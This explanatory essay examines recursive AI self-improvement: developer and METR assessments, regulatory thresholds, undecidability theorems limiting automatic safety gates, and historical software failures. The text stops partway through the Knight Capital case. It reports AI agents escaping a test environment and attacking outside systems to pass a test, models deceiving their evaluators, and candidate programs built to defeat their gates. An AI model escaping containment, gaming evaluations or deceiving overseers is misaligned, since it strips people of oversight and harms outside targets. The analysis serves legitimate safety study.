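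Self-modification makes such an argument harder to keep up to date. An argument based on how version 1 behaves may no longer apply to version 2. One based on barriers that no version can alter can cover many changes, but it still has to show that the barriers would hold against the most capable version.

A written case can also be weak. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on AI research and development, and found that the argument did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey about how people used its models. METR thought this was weak evidence about the overall risk because the survey had problems with its sample size and framing, and because people find such questions hard to answer accurately. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before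 automating all of it.

METR's later study suggests that this was happening. It found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role.

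### What developers say about their own loop

In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic describes three possible futures. Progress may stall, AI may do most of the development while people choose the direction, or AI may build its own successors. Anthropic thinks the evidence points to the second. It is least certain about alignment in the third, where alignment means how well a model's aims match what people want. Misalignment is rare in today's models, but it could compound as each model builds the next, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them". People might also fail to build the tools needed to detect this.

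The company found that its automated code reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, claude.ai. That makes it a useful extra check on the work of good engineers, but as the only check it would have missed the other two thirds.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further in his September 2026 essay "We Must Pace the Frontier", which @IT's Japanese report *AI開発の進化なのに人類滅亡にもつながり得る「再帰的自己改善」とは* (2026) summarises. He wrote that progress had accelerated sharply since the summer, mainly because AI had become better at developing AI, and that recursive self-improvement was already starting across the industry. He thought that, if unchecked, it could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems, so developers should be extremely careful and consider whether to proceed at all. He also warned that a model might deceive the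 people or programs that evaluate it, and that rapid retraining makes monitoring and isolation harder to run, which leads to more mistakes in setting them up.

Developers have reasons other than safety to say such things. In Outlook Business' *Anthropic Says AI Can Build Itself, Asks Rivals to Slow Down* (2026), the AI researcher Gary Marcus describes Anthropic's interest in a pause, expressed ahead of its planned share sale, as rhetoric that requires no sacrifice. OpenAI did make some sacrifice in August, when it paused its largest planned frontier training run to strengthen safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

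Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), a newsletter post by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, interprets METR's findings in line with the view of AI as a normal technology. It distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, from strong recursion, in which the technology plans and builds its successor autonomously. Smiths using iron to make iron and railways carrying the rails for new railways are examples of weak recursion. The post argues that there is ample evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and almost none of strong recursion. It opposes handing AI companies over to AI, but for weak recursion it recommends placing outside evaluators in the companies, disclosing incidents, and conducting audits. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* is much more pessimistic about the same findings,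 arguing that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, with no clear bottleneck to prevent it.

Outsiders can't easily settle this, because Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the work harder to check, and says that publishing the causes of the speedup could help others go faster too. That may be true, but the redaction leaves the public without the kind of evidence a regulator would demand for a head scanner.

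### Where stronger safeguards should begin

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) documents that many companies' safety policies already list autonomous AI research as a risk. The companies have not agreed on which signals of self-improvement should trigger closer monitoring. The Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, started a project to address this with a grant of $875,000. In the first part of the project's series, *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement, and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

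A threshold based on configuration would depend on what a system can change and who approves the changes. Anthropic's policy includes a threshold based on speed, "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The company told investors that it might meet this threshold very soon, while Ajeya Cotra of METR thought it probably already had. Speed is hard to measure, especially before the acceleration has started, when it can't be measured at all. People can check a configuration before they switch the system on, as the FDA does with a change control plan. But a configuration threshold could miss a company where people still approve every change but no longer have time to read them, so a sensible rule would probably use both thresholds.

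The National Law Review's *When AI Runs Itself* suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which requires firms to name a supervisor for each automated system. Naming a supervisor would help with the tracing condition for meaningful control, which requires that some person both understands the system and knows they are accountable for it. But it would help only if the supervisor has enough time and information to understand what has changed.

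### Accidents that nobody designed

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some technologies will have serious accidents however carefully people run them. In these systems, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, which he called interactive complexity, and one event leads to the next too quickly for anyone to intervene, which he called tight coupling.

Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Backup pumps started, but someone had left their valves closed after maintenance. A relief valve then opened as intended but stuck open, while a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency supply, and part of the core melted. Each fault was minor,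 and the operators' decision made sense given what their instruments showed. Perrow added that more safety devices don't always help, because each is another part that can interact with the rest. Amodei has a similar worry about mistakes in setting up monitoring.

A self-modifying system can have both features. In the payments program, a gap in the tests let in a faulty routine. A seemingly sensible check then compared the repair with that routine and blocked it. At ten changes a day, several more changes could build on the fault before anyone investigated.

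Perrow's critics point to organisations such as aircraft carriers and air traffic control, which operate complex, hazardous systems with few serious accidents. They credit constant training and a habit of reporting small errors. Engineers can also loosen the coupling, for example by waiting a week between approving a change and installing it everywhere. Perrow himself wanted to abandon nuclear power but keep and improve air travel and chemical plants, because they had less potential for catastrophe or were harder to replace. His argument therefore supports partial control where the worst accident is tolerable.

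People can limit an accident only if they notice it in time. According to The National Law Review, in July 2026 more than 1,200 AI agents broke out of a developer's test environment, coordinated on a makeshift message board and attacked outside systems to pass a test. The developer didn't detect this until one of the targets began tracking the attack. The agents were pursuing a goal, so this wasn't purely an accident in Perrow's sense, but people have to notice this kind of failure too before they can limit it.

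### Failures that cannot be undone

Ordinary engineering also relies on learning from failure, and Yampolskiy objected that nobody can learn from an extinction. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a direct reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, disputes their claim that control is enough without alignment. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at the AI developer Anthropic, puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity within ten years above 10%, according to @IT, and says the company has no established plan for aligning a superintelligence.

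Engineers can reply that it is possible to reduce the risk of disasters that have never happened. Airlines do this by learning from near misses, and nuclear engineers do it by testing components separately. The July break-out could serve as a near miss. Learning from near misses works if small failures resemble large ones and the system stays much the same between them. Self-modification weakens both assumptions, since the system that causes the disaster may be many versions later than the one involved in the near miss.

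Narayanan would prevent such systems from getting that much power. He says a world in which AI owns and runs companies would already be a catastrophe for human dignity and democracy, even if the AI were aligned, and that people should use policy to stop it. But that policy would have to take effect before the harm occurred, and he and Kapoor generally want a stronger justification for precautionary restrictions, because there is no clear evidence yet that the harm will happen. If the harm is irreversible, clear evidence may come too late to prevent it. Narayanan and Kapoor don't rule out precaution, and limits on what people let AI do would presumably burden developers less than limits on which models they may release.

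Limits on outside use would not cover the companies' own research agents. *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. But it warns that research agents already have insider-level access to a company's most sensitive code, data and models, and that anyone who compromised one could subtly influence the AI systems built after it.

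## What the undecidability theorems rule out and what they leave possible

Engineers who accept imperfect control still need to know how good a gate can be. Part of the answer comes from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether that program will ever stop. Yampolskiy's survey of impossibility results includes theorems of this kind, and several preprints from 2026 apply them to programs that modify themselves. The theorems rule something out, but much less than some people who cite them claim.

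### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

It is often easy to tell whether a program will stop. For example, a program that adds ten numbers will stop, while one whose only instruction is to start again will run forever. The halting problem is to find one procedure that gives the right answer for every program and every input in finite time.

Suppose a procedure D could always correctly predict whether a given program would stop on a given input. Someone could then write a program G that takes the text of any program, uses D to predict whether that program would stop if given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When G is given its own text, it runs forever if D predicts that it will stop, and stops if D predicts that it will run forever. D is wrong either way, so no such procedure exists.

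The halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop, is undecidable, which means that no single procedure answers it correctly for every program in finite time. People may still be able to answer it for a particular program. Anyone who runs a program that stops will eventually see it stop, but waiting can't show that a program will never stop, because one that has run for a year may still stop the next day.

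In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice extended the result to almost every question about what programs do. He proved that if a property depends only on a program's behaviour, and some programs have it while others don't, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property.

The owners of the payments program want to know whether a proposed routine returns every payment in order, whatever list it receives. For any program X, someone could write a routine that runs X, ignores the result, and then sorts the list correctly. This routine is correct exactly when X stops, because otherwise it never returns anything. A gate that could correctly classify every possible sorting routine would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can do. A similar argument shows that no gate can determine, for every pair of programs, whether the new version behaves exactly like the old one.

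Rice's theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text. A gate can easily check whether a routine has fewer than 100 lines or contains an instruction that deletes files. If that instruction is the only way to delete files, and the routine can't run any other code, the check also guarantees something about behaviour, because a routine without the instruction can't delete files.

### From halting to harm

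Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, used the halting problem to argue that people can't contain a superintelligence. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the paper in 2021. They describe a program that runs any program T on an input I in isolation, then harms people if and only if T stops. A procedure that could tell whether any given program will harm anyone would therefore also solve the halting problem.

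Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever it would do harm and lets it act otherwise. Sealing the machine in a room with no connections wouldn't meet this definition, because it would also block everything useful.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply a result about all programs to a single superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program on any input. No procedure could then predict what it would do in every possible situation. But the same is true of an ordinary laptop with enough memory, and people use laptops without disaster. They acknowledge that billions of programs run on connected machines without any formal guarantee, and that people are justifiably confident in them. They doubt that this practical safety would extend to a superintelligence whose behaviour changes as it learns. That doubt is reasonable, but it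 doesn't follow from the theorem.

They also argue that considering only easier programs can't help, because a superintelligence would be written in a language that can express any computation and would take in the state of the world. But people write verified sorting routines in such languages too, so the relevant question is whether someone can analyse the particular program.

Their own example, the busy beaver, shows the difference between solving a problem in general and solving a single case. A busy beaver is a program that writes the most symbols before stopping, among all programs with the same number of internal states. No procedure can identify busy beavers of every size. In 2016 the five-state case was still open because nobody had proved that about 40 programs run forever. An online collaboration settled it in 2024 with a computer-checked proof, although the general problem remains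 undecidable. The six-state case is much harder. By 2010 people had found a six-state program that runs for more than 10³⁶⁵³⁴ steps before stopping.

The theorem rules out only a single algorithm that can determine, for every AI, whether it would do harm. The headline of the Max Planck Society's press release, *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, goes well beyond that. In the journal version, Alfonseca and colleagues claim that "total containment" is impossible, which is closer to what they proved. University of Cambridge researchers replied in CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the argument doesn't rule out practical work on the foundations of safety.

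### A candidate that does the opposite of what the gate expects

The theorems bear more directly on self-modification when a program's behavior can depend on the automatic gate that reviews it. *The Self-Improvement Problem*, a preprint (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026), models such a gate, V, which receives the current program p and a candidate q. V must always stop and output 1 to accept q or 0 to reject it.

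Moser and colleagues give a program the score J = 1 if it stops and outputs 1 when given the input 0, and J = 0 otherwise. A candidate q is an improvement on the current program p if J(q) > J(p). A gate is a program that decides whether to accept the candidate. A sound gate accepts only improvements, and a complete gate accepts every improvement. They prove that no gate is both sound and complete for this simple score.

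Let p be a program that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0, and suppose that V is sound and complete.

1. For any program e, write a new program f(e) that computes V(p, e). It outputs 0 if V accepts e, and 1 if V rejects e. Producing f(e) from e is a mechanical edit of the text.
2. By a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, for any such mechanical edit there is a program q that behaves exactly like f(q). So q runs the gate on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict calls for.
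3. V always answers, so q always stops.
4. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and J(q) = 0. The gate has accepted something that isn't an improvement, so it isn't sound.
5. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and J(q) = 1. The gate has rejected an improvement, so it isn't complete.

Either answer contradicts the assumption. The argument works for any score that depends only on behaviour, as long as one program can score higher than another. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this nearly restates Rice's theorem, but their proof also shows how to build the candidate that defeats a given gate. They also published a computer-checkable version of their main proofs.

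The damage is smaller than it looks. Suppose the payments program proposes a routine that contains a copy of the gate. If the gate accepts it, the routine drops repeated payments, and if the gate rejects it, the routine sorts correctly. The owners can reject it. The gate then misses a correct routine, but nobody needed it, because an ordinary sorting routine does the same thing without containing the gate. Similarly, once V has rejected Moser's q, q behaves just like a one-line program that outputs 1, which a gate could easily accept.

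### Search, chance and secrecy

Replacing a gate that judges every candidate with a searcher that only has to find one improvement does not remove the limit. Moser and colleagues prove that no searcher can always return an improvement from a list of proposals that contains one, even if it can read the code that generates the list. Their generator puts one special candidate first and fills the rest of the list with copies of the current program. The special candidate computes which proposal the searcher will return, then outputs 0 if that proposal is the special candidate itself and 1 otherwise. The special candidate is therefore bad if the searcher returns it, and is the only improvement in the list if the searcher returns anything else or nothing.

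Randomness doesn't get around the first theorem. Suppose a gate flips coins, always stops, and gives the right answer with a probability of at least 2/3 for every candidate. An ordinary program could work through the finitely many possible sequences of coin flips and take the majority answer. That program would be a perfect deterministic gate, which the theorem rules out.

Hiding the gate's code makes it harder for the proposer to write the candidate that defeats the gate, but that candidate still exists. A proposer that sees which of its candidates the gate accepts can also gradually learn to predict its decisions. If candidates come from a source that can't query the gate, see its decisions or model it, nobody can use the construction against the gate. Moser and colleagues consider this a strong restriction, and it would remove the feedback that most self-improving systems rely on.

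The theorems also don't cover a gate that consults people, because a person isn't a program that always stops with an answer. They therefore leave room for human judgement, but they don't show that it will be good.

### A guarantee for what fits in the time limit

Moser and colleagues recover a guarantee by setting limits in advance. Each candidate runs for at most T steps, the list contains a fixed number of candidates, and the generator has limited time to produce each one. The searcher returns the first candidate that scores higher than the current program within T steps. This procedure always stops, returns only candidates that meet this condition, and finds one whenever the list contains one.

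The self-referential trick now fails because a candidate would have to run the searcher to predict it. The searcher runs each candidate for up to T steps, so simulating the searcher takes more than T steps. The candidate runs out of time and scores 0.

Most test suites already work like this, with a timeout and a finite number of attempts. But the guarantee covers only the score within the time limit, and Moser and colleagues show that the true score can fall while this bounded score rises. In their example, each new version gets one more task right within the time limit but gets another wrong that the previous version got right only after the limit, a loss the gate doesn't measure. With ten tasks, the versions look like this.

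| Version | Right and in time | Right but too slow | Wrong | Bounded score | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The gate accepts every step, and after five steps the program gets half the tasks wrong. This can happen without any program tricking the gate. If users can't wait longer than the limit, the slow answers were worthless to them and the bounded score was the right measure. If the limit exists only to reduce the computation needed for testing, the decline is real. Moser and colleagues suggest occasionally testing with a much longer limit, which would reveal the lost answers. They leave open how fast the decline could be if the system adapts to the schedule of these longer tests.

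I worry more about this result than about the impossibility theorems because it applies to systems that run with timeouts, as practical systems do. But the chain is a constructed example, so it doesn't show how often real systems drift this way.

### What watching can and cannot confirm

In *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, also a preprint, Pérez-Acle (2026) asks what a gatekeeper can confirm about submitted programs if a machine must be able to check the evidence for each decision in finite time. One of his rules forbids the program from ever performing a certain operation, which he calls opening the safe.

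Seeing a program open the safe proves a breach, but a program that hasn't opened it after a million steps may still do so on the next one. Pérez-Acle gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. This program will never open the safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been unable to prove since the 18th century. Nobody has found a counterexample below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes every feasible test, but nobody can certify that it is safe.

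A gatekeeper can therefore have a rulebook that eventually catches every breach, but not one that clears every safe program and no others. Two of his other rules are harder to check. One requires a program to publish the same thing whichever of two secrets it holds, and the other requires it to eventually answer every request. No rulebook can confirm every breach of these rules, or every case of compliance. For example, a program that hasn't answered a request may only be slow, and one that has answered a thousand may never answer the next.

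He also proves that evidence can confirm a rule about visible behaviour only if a finite record settles it. A finite record can show that a program "calls the audit function on its first task", but not that it "never leaks data". He advises rule writers to prefer rules that a finite record can confirm, where they can. This makes compliance easier to check, but a program can call the audit function and then leak the data, so the rewritten rule may no longer be the one people wanted.

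### The price of a time limit

If the rule is only that a program must not open the safe within T steps, a gatekeeper can check this by running the program for T steps in an isolated environment. Pérez-Acle proves that no gatekeeper that is always right can be much faster in the worst case. For any gatekeeper, someone can write a short program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, so any verdict on that program reached well before T steps is wrong.

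He tried this on eight gatekeepers at eight time limits, from 8 to 1,024 steps. The gatekeeper that ran each program for the full time was right about all eight programs written against it. The other seven were each wrong about all eight programs written against them. They included one that ran programs for half the time, one that searched the text for the forbidden operation, and one that flipped a coin.

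Real computers have finite memory, so questions about their behavior are decidable in principle by checking every possible state. This is impractical even for a machine with 300 bits of memory, enough for about 37 letters, because it has 2³⁰⁰ possible states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

### A list that is good enough

A gatekeeper rarely has to classify every program. Pérez-Acle separates the programs a gatekeeper must admit from those it may admit but doesn't have to. The gatekeeper then needs a list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden ones. If a computer can always decide whether a program is on the list, the gatekeeper can meet all its obligations and always give an answer. The undecidability theorems don't rule this out, as long as the obligations are modest enough.

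The owners of the payments program could, for example, promise to admit any routine built from ten sorting methods they have already verified, combined in ways they have shown to be safe, and could reject everything else. Linux does something similar with eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of the operating system. Its checker admits only programs it can show to be safe, and it rejects some safe ones.

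### How often ordinary programs cause trouble

Pérez-Acle also measured how often the problem arises when nobody is trying to cause it. He generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each of eleven lengths from 4 to 24 instructions, and left out those whose true behaviour he couldn't establish. Of the rest, only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, a test of 8 steps missed 30.2%, one of 16 steps missed 2.9%, and one of 32 steps missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length.

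For the rule about secrets, longer tests didn't remove every error. Tests of 64 steps or more still wrongly rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on the programs' length. The wrongly rejected programs he examined published the same endless sequence for both secrets but at different speeds, so the test always found one run ahead of the other.

He concludes that the obstruction arises with adversarial programs and not with typical ones. This is convincing for random programs, but code that a capable system has optimized to pass a gate is not random, and it is usually not written to defeat the gate either. His safety test also runs each program on a single input. A longer run on one list might never reveal a fault like the one in the payments routine.

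### Whether safety survives the next change

In another preprint, *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) applies Rice's theorem to the step from one version of a program to the next. He represents self-modification as a rule Φ that turns any program x into its successor Φ(x). A change preserves the status of a safety property if x and Φ(x) both have the property or both lack it. He proves that, for a certain class of rules that make at least one safe program unsafe, no procedure can decide for every x whether the change preserves the property's status. The proof is sound because preserving that status under Φ is itself a property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

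From this he draws the much stronger conclusion that no algorithm can decide whether the next version will be safe, even if people know that the current one is. If so, people could give lasting certification only to a system whose behaviour has stopped changing, and so only to narrow AI.

His own example contradicts this conclusion. The safety property is that a program answers every input, and Φ turns each program into one that answers only the input 0, so no program is safe after the change. People who know that the current version is safe can therefore always predict correctly that the next version won't be. The general question is undecidable only because it is hard to tell whether the current version is safe, but his conclusion assumes that people already know this.

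A system can also keep changing and remain safe. For example, a program could answer addition questions from a table and reply "I don't know" if the answer isn't there. Each update would add one sum that a simple checker has confirmed. The program's behaviour would change with every update, but a short proof shows that it would never give a wrong answer. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that restricting the permitted changes can avoid his theorem, though it also reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement. He would presumably deny that such a system is general. But if a general system is one that may turn into any program at all, we should expect that nobody can guarantee what it will become.

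He also proved that a verifier can certify an endless series of unsafe versions if it tests only a finite set of inputs and accepts any program that handles them all correctly. This is a good argument against relying on tests alone, such as the 200 test lists. The theorem doesn't apply to a verifier that reads the code, because a proof about a sorting routine can cover every possible list.

He also argues that using one AI to supervise another only moves the problem to the supervisor, since a supervisor able to audit a general system would itself be general and self-modifying. But a supervisor, such as an external proof checker, doesn't have to be general or modify itself. His most practical warning is that a new version runs unchecked for a while if it starts work before the check on it is finished. Developers can prevent this by making it wait for the check.

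### Building from parts that already comply

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, a peer-reviewed paper in Scientific Reports, accept that Rice's theorem prevents anyone from checking every arbitrary system. They argue that developers should therefore build systems that are checkable from the start. Developers would begin with a finite set of parts and operations that provably meet the requirements and halt, and combine them only in ways that preserve both properties. This method yields an unlimited number of compliant systems, but not every possible one.

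They also propose a filter, in which a judge program checks each output of a model and the system returns a safe substitute if the output fails. This works for any model that is certain to stop, even one that nobody understands. In the payments program, the judge could check that the output contains exactly the same amounts as the input, in ascending order, which would have caught the missing payment on the first day. If the check failed, the system would return the result from the old, slower routine.

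Sorting suits this approach because its results are easy to check. Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written a correct judge, and acknowledge that this is the main practical difficulty. They also warn that an agent that uses a model in a loop can lose the guarantee, because the loop may never end and the judge checks only single outputs. Limiting the total number of steps guarantees that the loop ends, but a series of individually acceptable outputs could still be harmful together.

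The title of Melo and colleagues' paper overstates their result. If a program always stops and its inputs have a fixed size, its compliance is decidable, because a computer could in principle test every input. If the inputs can be any size, a guarantee that the program stops is not enough. For example, a program that takes an even number greater than 2 and reports whether it is the sum of two primes always stops, but showing that it never reports "no" would mean proving Goldbach's conjecture, which remains unproven. Even when the size is fixed, testing every input can be impractical, since a 1,000-bit input has about 10³⁰¹ possible values. Melo and colleagues concede that deciding compliance may be intractable and that a system that always stops may still be misaligned.

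Gumbau Mezquita correctly objects that no procedure can certify safety across all possible finite machines. This follows from a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. But developers need a guarantee only for the machine they use and the successors they allow. If every permitted change preserves that guarantee, they don't have to consider other machines.

### What a gate loses by rejecting what it cannot clear

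The theorems show that every gate misclassifies some program, but the program can differ from gate to gate. For any particular safe program, there is a sound gate that accepts it, such as one that accepts only a fixed list of safe programs that includes it. People can keep extending the list, but some safe programs will always be missing from it.

Soundness or completeness alone is also easy to achieve, since a gate that rejects everything is sound and one that accepts everything is complete. Useful gates for the sorting routine fall between these extremes.

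| Gate | Can it accept a faulty routine? | Can it reject a correct one? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | Yes | No |
| Requires 200 correct results within a time limit | Yes, if the fault is outside the tests | Yes, if the routine is too slow |
| Requires a checked proof | No, if the specification and the assumptions are right | Yes, if nobody supplies a proof |
| Rejects everything | No | Yes |

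A gate that accepts only changes it can prove are improvements, like the Gödel machine's, rejects infinitely many improvements, as Moser and colleagues point out. But that number is a poor measure of how much is lost, because many rejected programs do the same thing as a simpler program that the gate would accept. A developer, or the system itself, can often rewrite a rejected change in a form that is easier to check.

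Crude gates can reject many safe programs, however. Pérez-Acle studied machines small enough that he could work out the right answer in every case. A gate that admitted only machines with no forbidden operation accepted 71.9% of the safe machines with three states but only 47.3% of those with five. For the rule about secrets, a similar gate's share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. A better gate would accept more, but a simple list seems to get more restrictive as programs grow.

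Rejection is also not always the safe choice, since a gate that blocks a needed repair leaves the old fault in service.

### When the theorems would matter in practice

The theorems would constrain a real system if it could propose any code, and people needed an automatic gate to judge every change correctly and couldn't let it reject doubtful ones. People would also have to care about the system's behaviour beyond any time limit they could test. Many coding agents already write in languages that can express any computation. Their developers avoid the theorems' limits mainly by using timeouts and tolerating a gate that rejects some good changes and accepts some bad ones.

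A proposer that can predict the gate makes the worst cases more likely. It can do this without a copy of the gate, by learning from earlier decisions which faults get through. Some systems already try to beat their evaluators. In July 2026, agents broke out of a test environment to pass a test.

The pressure to accept doubtful changes may matter even more. Suppose a system proposes 1,000 changes a day and its gate clears all but 5% of them. A team of reviewers could probably examine the remaining 50. If the changes became more complicated and the uncleared share rose to 40%, the team would have 400 to examine. The company could leave those changes out and fall behind a less careful competitor, or install changes that neither the gate nor any person had properly checked.

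## How and why ordinary software departs from what its makers intended

The undecidability theorems concern all possible programs, but the programs that have killed people or bankrupted companies were mostly ordinary ones. People wrote, tested and reviewed them, and none of the programs acted to evade the checks it had to pass, yet the results were still not what the makers wanted. How far these cases apply to programs that change themselves depends on what caused the failures.

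A program can depart from its makers' intent in three ways. The specification may not capture what the makers intended, which is a failure of validation. The code may not meet the specification, which is a failure of verification. Or the inputs, hardware or neighbouring software may differ from what the makers assumed. For example, a payments program may sort amounts correctly until a new bank starts sending them as text instead of numbers. The program then sorts them alphabetically, putting "10" before "9", even though nobody has changed the sorting routine.

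### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996 Europe's new Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and exploded about 40 seconds into its first flight. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to a number too big for the space the software gave it.

Ariane 5 measured its orientation and movement with an inertial reference system, a unit with its own computer, and an identical unit ran as a backup. The design and software were practically the same as on the older Ariane 4. One routine aligned the unit before launch and served no purpose after lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On earlier rockets, this let the launch team restart a countdown that had stopped in its last seconds, without a realignment that took 45 minutes or more. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need it, but the project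 kept it so that the two rockets would share the same software.

The failure then went as follows.

1. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4, so a value that the alignment routine calculated from that speed grew larger than it ever could on the older rocket.
2. The routine converted this value from a 64-bit number to a 16-bit one, which can't hold anything above 32,767. The conversion failed and raised an error.
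3. The specification required a unit to shut down its processor after any such error. The backup shut down first, and the active unit did the same within a tenth of a second.
4. The active unit then sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer used as if it were flight data. The computer swivelled the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.
5. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the oncoming air, the boosters came off, and the self-destruct system worked as designed.

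Engineers had looked for this kind of error. They identified seven variables whose conversion could fail and protected four. They left the other three unprotected because the computer had a workload limit of 80% and they reasoned that these values were either physically limited or had a large safety margin. This reasoning was correct for Ariane 4. The project partners had also agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit on that trajectory. Engineers simulated the complete flight with software stand-ins for the two units. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found that a ground test with simulated flight data would have exposed the fault.

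The program behaved as specified, and the board wrote that the supplier "was only following the specification given to it". Engineers could probably have proved that the unit met this specification without preventing the failure. Trying to prove that no conversion could fail might have saved the rocket, because the proof would have required an upper limit on the speed, and someone would have had to look at the trajectory to set that limit.

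The shutdown rule was meant for components that break at random. It makes sense to stop such a component and switch to the spare, but a software fault is present in both copies. Writing the copies separately helps less than one might hope. When researchers produced several programs from one specification, two or more of them failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

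Nobody had changed the faulty routine. It had worked on Ariane 4, and only the rocket around it was new. A self-modifying agent takes the same risk when it stores a successful routine and reuses it in a different task, even if it copies the routine perfectly.

### Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL), a state-owned company. *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993) documents six massive overdoses between June 1985 and January 1987, though only eleven of the machines were in use.

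The machine could treat shallow tumours with electrons or deeper ones with X-rays. Each mode needed its own beam settings and a different position of a turntable in front of the beam. On 21 March 1986, at a cancer centre in Tyler, Texas, an experienced operator typed "x" for X-rays when she meant "e" for electrons. She noticed, moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and returned to the bottom of the screen within eight seconds.

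By then one part of the software had read the first entry and was setting the magnets that bend the beam, which takes about eight seconds. It was meant to check for edits during this time, but it checked only while a certain flag was on. A delay routine turned the flag off after its first pass, with several passes still to go, so this part of the software missed the correction. Another part read the correction and positioned the turntable for electrons. The screen showed the corrected prescription, and the software apparently did not check that the turntable matched the other settings.

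The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", which the manual didn't explain. It also showed a dose far below the prescribed one. The machine often stopped for trivial reasons, so the operator pressed the key to proceed. The patient had been prescribed 180 rads that day, but later simulations suggest that he received between 16,500 and 25,000 in less than a second. He died five months after the overdose. AECL's engineers couldn't reproduce the malfunction, and one reportedly told the hospital that the machine could not overdose a patient. On 11 April the same key sequence injured a second patient, who died three weeks later.

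The hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, then worked with the operator until they could produce the malfunction at will by typing fast. An AECL engineer could not reproduce it the next day until Hager explained that speed was necessary. The Tyler machine had treated more than 500 patients before the first accident. AECL's quality assurance manager said that the software had been tested for 2,700 hours, then clarified under questioning that he meant 2,700 hours of use. Hours of use are poor evidence against a fault that appears only when someone corrects one particular entry quickly.

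In January 1987 a patient in Yakima, Washington, received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of 86 because of a different fault. Before treatment, the software checked the turntable's position unless a certain variable was zero. It added 1 to that variable on each pass through the set-up routine, but the variable occupied one byte, which can hold numbers only up to 255. On every 256th pass the variable returned to zero, and the software skipped the check.

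The Therac-25's processor executed its code exactly, but the machine did not do what the operator had entered or what its screen displayed. It is hard to say whether the code violated its specification, because an FDA reviewer found that there was apparently no documented specification or test plan. AECL's 1983 safety analysis left out programming errors, yet it put the probability that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, without justifying the number.

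The older Therac-20 contained the same editing fault. At the University of Chicago, new students kept blowing its fuses because they made many mistakes and corrected them in unusual ways. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20 had separate hardware circuits that kept the beam off when the settings were wrong. AECL chose not to duplicate all of this hardware in the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Comparing the two machines is close to a controlled experiment, and the result supports engineers who want a simple, fixed barrier that the complicated program can't alter.

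### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On the morning of 1 August 2012, its automated order router sent millions of unintended orders, and the company lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how this happened.

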